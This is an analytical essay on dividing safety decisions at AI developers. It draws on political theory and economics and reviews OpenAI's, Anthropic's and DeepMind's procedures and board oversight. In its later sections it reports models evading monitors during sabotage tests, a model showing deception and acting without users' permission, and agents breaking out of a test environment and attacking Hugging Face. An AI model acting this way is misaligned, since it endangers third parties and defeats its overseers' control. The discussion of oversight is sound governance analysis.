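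John Adams used both arguments in *Thoughts on Government* (1776). He warned that a single assembly would be as liable to passion and prejudice as an individual, and that it would use the powers of government in its own interest if it held them all. A second assembly would help with the first problem only if the two were not swayed by the same passion at the same time. Vermeule notes that the calmer chamber should vote second if the purpose is to cool tempers, but that the order doesn't matter if the two chambers merely see things differently. Similarly, a safety body meant to restrain enthusiasm for a launch should vote after the enthusiasts have made their case.

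The best-known objection, attributed to the Abbé Sieyès, a political theorist of the French Revolution, is that a second chamber is superfluous if it agrees with the first and harmful if it disagrees. According to Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham similarly thought that a second chamber representing the same people as the first was useless at best and might obstruct necessary laws.

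Neither half of the dilemma holds if both chambers can make mistakes. Suppose 5% of models are unsafe and each of two independent committees errs 12.6% of the time. One approval reduces the risk that a model is unsafe from 5% to about 0.75%, and a second reduces it to about 0.11%, so agreement is informative. Disagreement can be useful too, even though 95% of the models that the first committee approved and the second then blocked would be safe. The second committee would still be worth having if a false approval was more than 19 times as bad as a false refusal. A developer that judged its safety body by how often its vetoes were necessary would be tempted to abolish it.

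James Wilson, one of the framers of the American Constitution, thought that two chambers deliberating apart could make better-informed laws than one, according to Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Argument Against Bicameralism*. That is a good argument if separation leads them to gather different facts or prevents one from copying the other. The same article says that Centinel, a pseudonymous critic of the Constitution, feared that each chamber could blame the other for bad laws. Two safety bodies could also blame each other for bad decisions, so each should record its own verdict and reasons.

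Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), weighed the harm that collective decisions can do to people who oppose them against the time and effort of reaching agreement. They saw little reason for the extra effort of a second house unless the two houses represented people on significantly different bases. Their conclusion about interests resembles the one about evidence, that duplicating the first house achieves little. Grofman, Brunell and Feld, in *Towards a theory of bicameralism* (2012), describe the book's contributions to the subject as neglected.

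In 1992, Saul Levmore and William Riker each compared a second chamber with a supermajority in a single one. Levmore was concerned that whoever controls the agenda can sometimes win by choosing the order of votes. This is harder with two chambers that each control their own agenda, an advantage over a pooled body of 14 that the arithmetic leaves out. For example, a manager who could get a model approved by having one committee vote separately on each condition might fail if another committee voted on the release as a whole. But fixing the question in advance, as suggested earlier, would give much the same protection.

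Riker's argument concerned issues on which every proposal would lose a majority vote to some other proposal. He thought two chambers would tend to delay decisions on such issues while still letting through proposals with stable majority support, which a supermajority rule might block. His argument could matter when a committee is choosing among several forms of restricted release, but it is less relevant to a choice between approving and refusing a particular model.

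George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) is about people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding a veto player cannot make more changes possible, and it has no effect when the new player would accept everything the existing players can agree on. In his theory, a second board with exactly the same goals as the first would therefore add nothing. In Sah and Stiglitz's model it could still help, because people who want the same thing may judge the evidence differently.

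Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* sets out the simplest version of the veto argument. If one chamber passes *N* laws and a new veto player rejects *n* of them, *N* − *n* remain. This assumes that the first chamber will keep passing the same laws once it knows someone else will review them. Vermeule thinks its behaviour will change, though he says nobody can predict in general whether for better or worse.

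Vermeule prefers advisory second opinions, other things being equal, because binding ones need a rule for when the first and second opinions disagree. That reasoning is sensible for most decisions, but it is less persuasive when the decision-maker bears only part of the harm, as the developer did in the example above.

### Many developers and many vetoes

Even a developer with excellent internal checks cannot stop another company from releasing a similar model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers well-meaning people who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If each acts on their own estimate of the benefits, the person who most overestimates them decides for everyone, and the group acts more often than it should. The paper recommends that each person give less weight to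 their own judgement and more to what the group would decide.

Suppose five developers could each publish the weights of the same unsafe model, and each relies on one committee that errs 12.6% of the time. Any one committee's approval is enough for the model to be published, as in the arrangement where either of two bodies may approve. If the committees' errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer publishes is 49%. In practice, developers use similar tests and hire from the same places, so their errors would tend to coincide and the chance would be lower.

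Vetoes have the opposite effect. If five such committees could each block a single developer's release, the most pessimistic one would decide the outcome. They would almost never all approve an unsafe model, but at least one would block a safe model 49% of the time.

Combining the two structures can reduce both errors. Sah and Stiglitz analyse a polyarchy of hierarchies, in which several organisations can act separately but each has its own layers of approval. They loosely compare this to a market economy. If each of the five developers required approval from two independent committees, the chance that at least one would publish the unsafe model would fall from 49% to 7.7%. The chance that all five would refuse a safe model would be less than 0.1%. A false refusal by one developer may therefore harm society less than it harms the developer, if competitors offer something similar.

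In Sah and Stiglitz's model, enough layers and independent evaluators can eliminate errors almost completely. Sah (1991) points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that, in a similar engineering result, complete reliability requires infinitely many components and therefore an infinite cost. Independent safety experts are also expensive and scarce.

Governments might instead prevent developers from acting alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists multiparty control among the possible ways to prevent risky training runs. If several parties had to authorise the computing power for such a run, one optimistic developer could no longer decide for everyone. But if every party had to consent, one overly pessimistic party could stop a safe run.

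### When checkers relax

The worry that two bodies will each rely on the other also arises in nuclear security. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards may leave the work to one another and that a single cause may make them all fail. He also warned that managers who feel safer may take greater risks, and that a new guard may be a thief.

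Vermeule cites research on compulsory second opinions in medicine, which suggests that doctors may become more diligent when they know a colleague will check their diagnosis. They may also become sloppier, because they expect the colleague to catch mistakes, or too conventional, because they expect the colleague to reject anything unusual. A safety committee whose decisions are reviewed could react in all three ways. It might check routine items more carefully but avoid an unfamiliar concern that it would struggle to defend.

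Legislatures are a plausible case of misplaced trust. Brown and Garlick (2023) use data on more than 180,000 bills from 44 American states to examine the idea that legislators who lack the resources to scrutinise the other chamber's bills properly trust its vetting instead, so each chamber's bills reach the governor with little opposition from the other. According to Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?*, American courts adopted a very lenient test for ordinary economic laws partly because stricter review might encourage legislators to be careless.

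If two bodies gather evidence independently, they would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of a second approval. In the example, each committee approves 12.6% of unsafe models when it is careful. Each would have to approve about 35%, nearly three times as many, before the pair let through as many unsafe models as one careful committee. If only one became less careful, the pair would still approve no more unsafe models than the careful committee alone.

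The danger is much greater if the first body prepares the file that both read. Suppose its staff test less thoroughly because they expect the second body to find any problems, and the file is now misleading one time in four instead of one time in ten. The two committees would then approve about 20% of unsafe models, the same as a single committee reading the original file, but they would refuse about 42% of safe models, compared with the single committee's 20%.

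Vermeule suggests two ways to stop a second reviewer from copying the first. The company can give the reviewer all the evidence behind the first opinion, or it can withhold the opinion itself. A safety body could receive the raw test results and vote before learning what the first committee decided. But if the testing was careless or selective, the safety body would also need the power to order its own tests.

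## Separating those who build, assess, approve and audit

Unlike the evaluators in Sah and Stiglitz's model, people inside a developer may want different outcomes. They can agree on all the facts and still disagree about a release, because some of them gain more from it than others. Dividing power can then change the decision even when nobody has misread the evidence.

The people who build a model often own shares in the company, and a successful launch helps their careers. The company may also have made commitments that a pause would put at risk. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The article argues that a company with such bills to pay has strong reasons not to pause, even if its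 own safety staff advise it to.

In the earlier example, everyone put the risk at 5%, while society would tolerate about 1% and the developer about 9%. Suppose the developer must also get approval from an assessor. If her pay rises and falls with the company's fortunes, she treats a false approval as ten times as bad as a false refusal, just as the developer does, and she approves. If she loses half as much from a false refusal, she treats a false approval as 20 times as bad, tolerates a risk of 1/21, or 4.8%, and refuses, even though she has no new information. How a company pays its assessors can therefore decide a close case, which is a good reason to keep shares and launch bonuses out of their pay.

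### Giving each office a reason to resist

James Madison, one of the framers of the American Constitution, doubted that written limits would keep officials within their powers. In *Federalist* No. 48 (1788) he called such limits "parchment barriers". In No. 51 he proposed giving the people who run each branch of government the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that the system would not rely on their virtue. He added that the members of one branch should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment and pay. If executives choose and pay the committee that reviews their releases, the committee lacks both kinds of independence.

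*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) models when dividing power restrains officials who can take public money for themselves and whom voters can dismiss afterwards. If two officials can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent, both take too much, and voters may end up worse off than under a single ruler. Separation restrains the officials only if their interests conflict and both must consent to the same decision. For example, one official might propose the size of the budget and the other how to spend it. The first then has little reason to inflate the total, because the second would capture the increase.

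For a developer, this means that a head of safety with a large budget and an impressive title does little to restrain the chief executive unless a release needs both their signatures. The result also assumes that somebody can dismiss both officials and that the two do not agree to share the proceeds, but executives who both hold shares in the company already share its profits.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* who should collect the evidence. They assumed that an organisation can reward investigators based on the decision it reaches but not on their effort, which nobody can observe. Suppose a company can release a model fully, restrict its release or refuse to release it, and that it restricts the release if the evidence is absent or evenly balanced. One investigation looks for grounds for full release and another for grounds for refusal. Each costs *K* and finds evidence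 with probability *x*.

A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the evidence moves the decision away from the default will earn it with probability *x* if she carries out one investigation and 2*x*(1 − *x*) if she carries out both. The second investigation adds only *x*(1 − 2*x*) to her chance of a bonus, because what she finds may cancel what she already has. If *x* is one half or more, the second investigation leaves her chance unchanged or lowers it, so no bonus of this kind will persuade her to do it. If two advocates instead each earn a bonus only when the decision goes their way, each wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*) if she investigates and never wins if she doesn't, so a large enough bonus will always persuade them to investigate.

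If *x* is 40%, the second investigation raises the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points, whereas an advocate's work raises hers by 24. The neutral investigator would need a bonus of 12.5*K* and could expect to earn 6*K* for work that costs her 2*K*. The two advocates would do the same work for 2*K* between them. (The 40% is invented.)

This is a good argument for appointing someone to build the case against a release, but in the model, both advocates are equally likely to find evidence. At a developer, the side that wants the release usually has more staff and runs most of the tests. Advocates also have reason to hide evidence that hurts their side. Whoever argues for refusal therefore needs a budget and direct access to the raw test results.

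Supervisors can also collude with the people they supervise. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and Martimort considered regulators who learn something a firm would rather hide and might keep quiet in return for a favour. A single regulator who knows everything can demand a large favour. If two regulators each learn a different part without knowing what the other has found, each can extract less from the firm, and the public can spend less to keep both honest.

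Inside a company, the favour is more likely to be a promotion than a bribe. As a much simplified example, suppose hiding a failed test is worth $10 million to the managers. If one assessor knows about it, her silence is worth up to $10 million to them. If a second assessor has an even chance of finding and reporting the same failure, the first one's silence is worth at most $5 million. Adding the second assessor loses this benefit if the two bargain with the managers together. Keeping them apart would make that harder, but the earlier evidence suggests that committees decide better when members pool what they know. A sensible compromise is for each assessor to send written findings to the board before conferring with anyone.

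### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies already have a standard way to divide this work, the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. It assigns responsibility for risk to different groups within a company. At an AI developer it would work roughly as follows.

1. The research and product teams own the risk. They train the model, run tests, build safeguards and fix whatever goes wrong.
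2. A risk function advises those teams and challenges their conclusions. It might ask why they cut a biology test short and tell them to repeat it.
3. Internal audit checks whether both groups did what the company's policies require. Its head reports to the board, whereas the risk function remains part of management.

Internal auditors do not approve releases, because they would then be auditing their own decisions. Management approves them under the board's oversight, so a chief executive could follow this governance model and still overrule everyone else in it. The model separates assessment and audit from building, but it lacks the joint consent that Persson, Roland and Tabellini require.

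Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could expose risks that no team had taken responsibility for, make risk management more effective and help boards oversee management. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) adds that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that auditing adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Finding such auditors may be the hardest problem to solve, because few can judge whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was difficult enough.

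OpenAI moved in a different direction in July 2026, when it broke up the Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, and gave biological and cyber risk to senior staff inside existing teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. This may bring expertise closer to the daily work. But no single team now sees all the risks, and assessors who sit beside the builders may find it harder to challenge them. OpenAI still slowed development of its Astra model the following month, so the change did not prevent restraint. The Next Web notes that the company has not said who made the decision to slow down.

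### Making the builders argue for safety

A safety case gives an assessor something definite to challenge. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace such cases to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for development, including training and internal use, as well as deployment. The builders have to show why the model is safe enough, and cannot rely on a lack of evidence that it is dangerous.

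OpenAI's statement of 28 September 2026 gives an idea of what such a case would contain. The statement would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The main claim might be that continuing a run is acceptably safe. Three claims could support it: that training does not reward the model for cheating, that the model cannot escape its isolated test environment, and that monitors would catch a dangerous action in time to stop it. The evidence might include results from having earlier versions of the model attack the test environment.

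Setting the argument out in this way shows an assessor which claims to challenge. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra would do this unprompted, and it found the model better aligned than its predecessor. Still, a safety case for a model like Astra would need to rely less on the claim about monitoring and more on the claim about containment.

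The guidelines also recommend keeping unalterable records of agents' activity, which would help anyone investigating an incident. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. A safety case divides power only if someone other than its writer decides whether it is good enough.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This shows that a company can tighten its security and judge the result good enough while still leaving vulnerabilities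 that outsiders can find, though it doesn't show that resuming was a mistake.

### The developers' written procedures

The three best-known developers all separate assessment from building to some degree. They differ in whether the assessors can refuse.

| Developer | Who proposes | Who assesses | Who decides | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company teams, through reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The board |
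| Anthropic | Company teams, through risk reports | Senior officers, with outside reviewers in some cases | The chief executive and chief science officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, for large advances in capability |
| Google DeepMind | Company teams, through a response plan | Safety and compliance councils | One or more of those councils | No body named |

Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a borderline model, and it can ask for deeper tests. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may renew the members' one-year terms. The chair settles any disagreement within the group. Leadership can also make decisions without hearing from the group, because the framework does not let the group "filibuster".

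OpenAI still referred to these rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. That document also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is useful because it gives an auditor something to check later. By November, OpenAI was saying that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That sounds weaker than the 2025 text, which had the group review every deployment it covered, but the November wording comes from a short public summary and may just be less precise.

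The company also writes the standards it has to meet. The 2025 framework called for halting development of any model at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. When the company decided in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level, it introduced stricter security requirements, allowed work that met them to continue and kept much of the rest paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This may have been a reasonable response, but OpenAI both set the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

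More junior staff may have greater power to stop a run than the advisory group does. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, which must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. When the advisory group is uncertain, it can only give advice.

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers found more deception and a tendency to act without users' permission. This is good evidence that internal assessors can influence a release. But the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users anyway. That makes the case a weak test of whether assessors can resist commercial pressure. A stronger test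 would be a model that customers wanted but the assessors did not trust.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave a larger role to one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. Under version 2.2, from 2025, that officer and the chief executive made the final decisions together. Version 3.0, from February 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months, covering threats, evidence, safeguards and past decisions. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each veto large advances in capability. If so, Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to requiring joint consent, although two of the four are executives with an interest in the company's success.

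In the same policy, Anthropic promises only to work towards comprehensive, public outside review of the risk reports. Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* (June 2026) described the policy as providing for executive approvals and "in some cases external review". Mowshowitz regards version 3.0 as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. That is a fair criticism of every developer's safety framework. A veto offers little protection if the person it restrains can remove it, so the power to amend the rules also needs to be divided.

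Google DeepMind's councils approve plans as well as give advice. According to text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when tests reach an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council review and approve the response plan. This gives them more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. But the wording does not specify which council must approve, and a manager who could choose would naturally pick the most sympathetic one.

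### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for putting these controls and audits in place, CNA reports.

| Layer | Task | Dates set on 3 December |
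|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
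| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | Meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, and the companies say only that they "will aim to" hold the committee meeting by the January date. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord's text does not support making the commitments law immediately and says only that this may make sense "over time". The companies still have some reason to comply, since a missed date would be embarrassing and easy to spot. OpenAI has already presented its November agreements with embedded evaluators as meeting the accord.

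The arrangement resembles the three lines model with a compulsory outside auditor, and it has the same gap. All four layers monitor, check or oversee, but none has to consent before a training run or a release. A board committee could use its ordinary powers to stop either, but the accord does not oblige it to vote. The accord would make a developer better informed about its risks without changing who decides whether to take them.

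### Assessors on the company's payroll

Nearly all of these assessors are employees of the company they assess, and the company also pays the external auditor. A sceptic can reasonably say that this is no separation at all, since people rarely act against those who pay them. Companies can reduce the problem mainly through protected reporting lines, whistleblower channels and recorded dissent.

A protected reporting line means that only the board can hire, dismiss or set the pay of the head of risk or internal audit. The company still pays that person, but the executives under review cannot threaten to cut the pay. Madison accepted that the executive branch would help choose judges because permanent tenure would soon end their dependence on whoever appointed them. OpenAI's renewable one-year terms for advisers have the opposite effect, because an adviser who wants to stay must please the leadership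 every year. Reporting to the board helps less if the directors themselves want to release the model. OpenAI's directors have a duty to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

Whistleblower channels make it harder to keep a bad result secret. Suppose ten employees know that managers have hidden a failed test, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 35%. If better protection raises each person's chance of reporting to 20%, that falls to 11%. Real employees' decisions would be less independent because they share the same fears, but legal protection could reduce those fears. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that whistleblower protection for AI staff could win large majorities in the new Congress.

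OpenAI already lets any employee report suspected breaches of its framework and says it will investigate them. Such a channel is safer if it leads to the board or to internal audit, as Schuett suggests, because the complaint may be about the executives.

Recording dissent makes it harder for an executive to claim later that nobody gave a warning. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendations. But the chair decides for the group, so the record could leave out members who disagreed. It would be better if each member wrote down a view before the chair decided, and if any executive who overruled the group gave written reasons, though some members may write less frankly if they expect a court to read their words.

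These protections make honest advice more likely, and an executive who wants to avoid disasters will often follow it. They do not help when the executive accepts the assessors' estimate of the risk but cares less about the harm, as the developer did in the earlier example. In that case, only an assessor with the power to refuse could stop the release.

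## The board safety committee as the single deciding body

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that managers propose. The committee is a small group of directors led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. This makes OpenAI the best available case of single-chamber oversight, in which one body makes the final decision. The committee's written powers are fairly strong, but it is much less clear how many decisions it makes in practice.

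### From advice to a power to halt

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May, it could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members were chief executive Sam Altman, three other directors and five of the company's technical and policy experts. Morris (2024) reported in September that Altman had left. The new committee consisted of Kolter, Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora), Paul Nakasone (a retired general) and Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony). According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would share with the full board "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". OpenAI (2025) described this power in almost the same words the following February.

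The wording became stronger that October. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected because a charity controlled that arm. In return for their consent, OpenAI made commitments to both. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model falls within the risk limits that would normally allow the company to release it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitment in nearly the same words.

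A power to delay suggests that the release will eventually go ahead, whereas a halt can be permanent. The provision about risk limits may matter more, because it means managers cannot defeat an objection simply by showing that a model passed the company's own tests. The committee can therefore act on a concern that nobody had thought to test for.

The power itself may not have been new. In the California text, the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, which suggests that it already existed. The committee's original powers come from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The agreements clearly added an outside party with an interest in the matter. OpenAI must notify the California attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute over the memorandum.

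The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases but not training runs. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OpenAI promises the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, and the committee's remit includes model development. Read broadly, that right would cover the decision to start or resume a large training run, but it could also be read to cover only the company's general procedures. Which reading is correct depends on a contract that OpenAI has not made public, although the critics at Not For Private Gain have asked it to disclose the relevant language.

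A right to halt only releases leaves a serious gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a right could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was not releasing anything.

### Who sits on it and what they see

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company. Kolter cannot be a director of the operating company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive. In an interview in Fortune (2025), he said the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including harm to users' mental health.

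In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded a nonprofit research centre, and advises the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is an unusually independent choice. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

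Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the operating company's board, so he seems to fill the second nonprofit-only seat that the attorneys general required OpenAI to create within a year. But if the other members from 2024 still serve, three of the committee's five members also sit on the board of the company they oversee. D'Angelo's company is also a major OpenAI customer. The agreements require all committee members to consider only the mission in safety decisions, but no one can easily check what a director considered when voting.

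The members also depend on the company for most of what they know. They are briefed by its leaders on safety evaluations for major releases and receive regular reports on technical assessments and models already in use. They also meet people from the safety and security teams, which gives them some chance to hear a different account. But they are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

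### Holding the vote without making the decision

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which tends to go to whoever has the relevant information.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth pursuing, and the boss has the right to decide. If the boss finds out, she chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends the one he prefers, and she approves it if she thinks their interests are close enough. Choosing blindly would be worse, since some of the projects are disastrous. If neither finds out, they pursue no project.

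Suppose a safety committee learns enough to judge a release plan for itself 20% of the time, and managers do so 90% of the time, independently of the committee. (These figures are invented.) The committee will make its own choice in 20% of cases and approve the managers' choice in 72%, and there will be no release in the remaining 8%. The minutes would record the committee approving 92% of plans, but it would have made the decision itself in fewer than a quarter of those cases. If it hired investigators and could judge for itself half the time, it would decide in 50% of cases and approve the managers' choice in 45%.

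Better oversight also has a drawback in the model. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. Engineers might likewise put less effort into finding a safe way to release a model if they expected the committee to choose a different plan. This effect is probably small at OpenAI, because managers there have strong commercial reasons to find a safe way whoever decides.

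In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss approves what she doesn't understand only because she trusts her subordinate enough. A safety committee with less trust can withhold approval until it has seen more information, and OpenAI's committee has sometimes done something like this. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay "two times", and that on many other occasions its requests for information or data had held up a model before the final review.

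This partly answers an objection that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen raised in October 2025. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. Kolter also said that managers had not pushed back. They may respect the committee, or it may never have asked for a delay they had much reason to resist. We can't tell without knowing which models it delayed, or for how long.

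A committee can only question decisions it knows about. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Staff made each of these decisions, and OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about any of them. If it didn't, managers and engineers had all the real authority over the most dangerous step.

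An earlier safety body had a similar weakness. OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before deployment. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in 2026 that in an early test Microsoft had offered a version of GPT-4 to users in India through Bing before the board had reviewed it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model was very risky, but wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

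A review board cannot refuse a model that nobody submits to it. A company could reduce this risk by configuring its systems not to serve a model to outsiders until the reviewers have recorded their approval. Someone who controls those systems might still bypass the lock, but would find it hard to claim they had done so by mistake.

### The board that dismissed Altman

Even a well-informed board may be unable to enforce its decisions. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six directors supported the decision, and the board had a clear legal right to make it. Nearly all the company's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

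More evidence emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI came to trial. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, testified that he had been weighing concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth. Courthouse News reports that former directors and an employee described raising concerns about safety processes. One of those directors, Helen Toner, said the nonprofit's original mission was "deeply related" to safety.

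Musk owns a competitor to OpenAI, which argued that he had sued to undermine it. The witnesses also had their own reputations to defend. Still, several people who had worked closely with Altman gave broadly consistent accounts.

One reading of these events is that a small majority made a mistake. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or letting him answer their concerns. Sutskever changed his mind within days and signed the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. If this reading is right, four people with similar information confirmed one another's judgement, and a second body or a compulsory wait might have stopped them.

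On the other reading, the majority was right, or at least reasonable, but lacked the support to make its decision last. Sutskever's year of doubts makes the decision look less impulsive, and Murati's testimony supports the directors' complaint about candour. But the directors had only the legal right to dismiss Altman, while the employees and Microsoft could leave them in control of an almost empty company. The employees also had a financial reason to resist, since their shares would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed. A second internal vote would not have helped the directors, who needed allies the company could not ignore and a public explanation strong enough to win them.

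The testimony strongly suggests that the directors had real grounds for concern, though it does not prove that dismissing Altman was the right remedy. His return shows only that the board could not enforce its decision. A dispute over a release might go differently, since employees may care more about losing a popular chief executive than about a late product. But a refusal to release a model could provoke a similar revolt if it threatened the company's funding. The attorneys general hold written commitments about the committee's powers, which gives it at least one ally that the directors of 2023 lacked.

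### OpenAI's decisions from August to October 2026

OpenAI slowed, restricted, paused or abandoned several projects in these months. In its public statements, it described a definite role for the committee only in the review of the Hugging Face attack, which it said it was conducting "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026).

| Decision | Who announced or explained it | Evidence about who decided |
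|---|---|---|
| Slow work on Astra, from 7 August | The company | Points to management; no committee vote reported |
| Pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks, announced 18 August | The company and its chief scientist | Points to management; no committee vote reported |
| Restart the largest run, 28 August | The company | Points to management; no committee vote reported |
| Release Astra with restrictions, September | The company and its research staff | Unclear; within the committee's power to halt |
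| Pause training of the most capable models in September and resume on 1 October | The company | Unclear; neither decision attributed to a named body |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Altman, after researchers' tests | Points to management; no committee vote reported |

The first slowdown began when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability in its *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company told the White House voluntarily. The two-week training pause was a separate response to both Astra and the Hugging Face attack. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do.

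OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered, and said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and restarted it once new safety requirements were in place. A safety committee might want to approve the restart of a run this size, but OpenAI did not mention the committee in its announcement.

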